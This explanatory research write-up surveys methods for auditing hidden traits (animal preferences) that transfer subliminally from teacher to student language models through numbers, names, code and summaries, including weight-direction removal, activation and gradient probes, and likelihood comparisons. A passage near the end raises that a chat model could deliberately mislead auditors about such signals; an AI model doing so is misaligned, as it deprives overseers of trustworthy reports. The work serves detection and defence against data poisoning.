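Egan and colleagues gave ten kinds of task to Qwen2.5-7B teachers, each with a preference for one of nine animals. The teachers continued lists of numbers, colours, minerals, chemical elements, musical instruments and people's names, wrote code, summarised news stories, and reasoned through maths and common-sense questions. Another model removed answers that hinted at the animal. For example, the teacher that preferred lions had given the names Lionel and Leo unusually often.

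To test the estimate, they calculated it from nine of the tasks and used it on the student trained on the tenth. The student's weights became

original weights + Δ − α(Δ · û)û

where Δ is the change that training made, û is the estimated direction, and α controls how much of that direction to remove. At α = 1 nothing of it is left. In every task, some value between 0 and 1 removed the preference without harming performance, which they measured for all the tasks except code. The preference in a student trained on numbers thus has enough in common with the preferences in students trained on names, code and news summaries for one direction to remove it.

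Naming an unknown trait requires a much larger α. With α between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the teacher's animal even when asked about something else, such as the capital of France. An investigator could notice this without thinking to ask about animals. At higher values, the model produced nonsense.

The explanation for this is incomplete. Egan and colleagues describe a large α as amplifying the trait, because the size of the change along û grows. But the formula subtracts that direction, so at α = 6 the student has five times the original change with the opposite sign. The student still talks about owls, although one might expect the reversed change to make an owl-loving model avoid them. Perhaps any large change along û, positive or negative, makes the model bring up the topic. If so, û may reflect the trait's topic more than whether the model likes it.

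The first assumption could also fail. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait with uneven transfer is less dangerous because students don't reliably acquire it. Yet in their news summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all. A company that trains on only one dataset would care how much a trait transfers from that dataset, even if it hardly transfers from others.

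STIFLE also takes more compute than the other methods because it requires training a student for each dataset. It can find only what those students learn, so it would miss a preference that the usual training fails to pass on, although SALVE might still recover that preference from the numbers. So far Egan and colleagues have tested STIFLE only on animal preferences set by prompts, in one model and with one LoRA rank.

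### With activations or gradients alone

Running the original model on the suspicious numbers and examining its internal state would take less compute, since it needs no search or training. Hadley and Gultepe tried this with Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the model's average internal state on 512 answers from a steered teacher and on 512 control answers. The difference had no detectable relation to the teacher's animal. It didn't match the animal's steering vector, it didn't give animal words higher scores when they read it through the output embedding, and adding it to the model didn't change the model's favourite animal.

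Gradients show how the model's state would have to change to make the numbers more probable. For Gemma, the average gradient on a steered teacher's numbers resembled the vector for that teacher's animal more than those for other animals. Adding the gradient to the model raised the model's preference for that animal somewhat. In Llama, the resemblance was weaker and adding the gradient had no clear effect. For prompted teachers, neither activations nor gradients revealed the animal in either model.

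The last layer shows why gradients can contain a signal that activations lack. As in a student's training, the numbers push each token's score by the difference between the teacher's probability and the model's. The resulting push on the model's final state is, on average,

push = Σ_t [P(t | teacher) − P(t | model)] u_t

where u_t is the output row for token t. The gradient therefore isolates the difference that the trait made. An activation mostly reflects the digits the model has just read, and a 7 looks the same whoever wrote it.

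The formula also shows why steering should leave a recognisable gradient. If the teacher added a small vector v to the final state, then

v · push ≈ the variance of u_t · v across tokens, weighted by their probabilities

A variance can't be negative, so part of the push is in the direction of v, though that part may be small. Hadley and Gultepe added their vectors in an earlier layer, where the calculation is more complicated, but the same reasoning holds approximately.

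A prompt changes the model's state differently at different positions, so the changes may partly cancel when we average them. The choice of vectors may also matter. Unlike Blank and colleagues, Hadley and Gultepe didn't take theirs from the trait prompt. An audit with vectors from the prompt might succeed where this one failed, but it would still need a vector for every suspected trait. Hadley and Gultepe say they probably wouldn't have identified the animals without the correct vectors, even from the steered teachers' gradients.

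### Why the model can't simply answer the question

Predicting the lists and answering a question about who wrote them are different calculations, even with the same weights. The likelihood method runs the model on every list under each of the two prompts, compares the probabilities at every token, and adds up thousands of tiny differences. A model that is given the lists and a question about them does not ordinarily process the lists again under an imagined prompt and subtract one result from the other.

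Hadley and Gultepe found no sign that reading an owl lover's numbers puts the model into a state like the one an owl prompt produces, at least in the average activations they measured. Their result fits this explanation, because a model in that state might be able to name the owl.

In SALVE, training collects the evidence from thousands of answers into a soft prompt, which sits where a system prompt would. The same Qwen model that wrote the numbers then puts the soft prompt into words, and usually names the right animal. So the model has the words for the trait, but it can't collect the evidence by reading alone.

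Amram suggests instead that the model contains information that its "Assistant persona", the character it learned to play in chat training, isn't aware of. The evidence doesn't require this, because a mismatch between the two calculations would produce the same failure. Either way, a chat model could deliberately mislead us when we ask for its judgement, whereas a likelihood calculation with a base model doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Amram cautions that more capable models may have more control over such signals.

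Hu and colleagues also repeated all the searches with a visible pattern, after telling a teacher to write only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7. GPT-5.4-mini, which had never named an animal in 20 attempts, worked out this rule in all five attempts.
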